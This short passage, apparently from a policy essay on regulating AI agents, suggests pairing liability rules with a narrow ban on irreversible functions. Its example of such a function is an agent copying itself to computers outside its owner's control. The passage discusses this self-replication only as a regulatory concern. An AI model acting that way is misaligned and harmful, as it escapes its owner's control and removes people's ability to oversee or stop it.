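A legislature can use both approaches, leaving most agents to liability and duties tied to particular uses, and banning only a few functions whose results nobody could undo, such as an agent copying itself to computers outside its owner's control. Inspectors would then have far fewer borderline cases to argue about, but they would still have to find people running banned agents on their own graphics cards.
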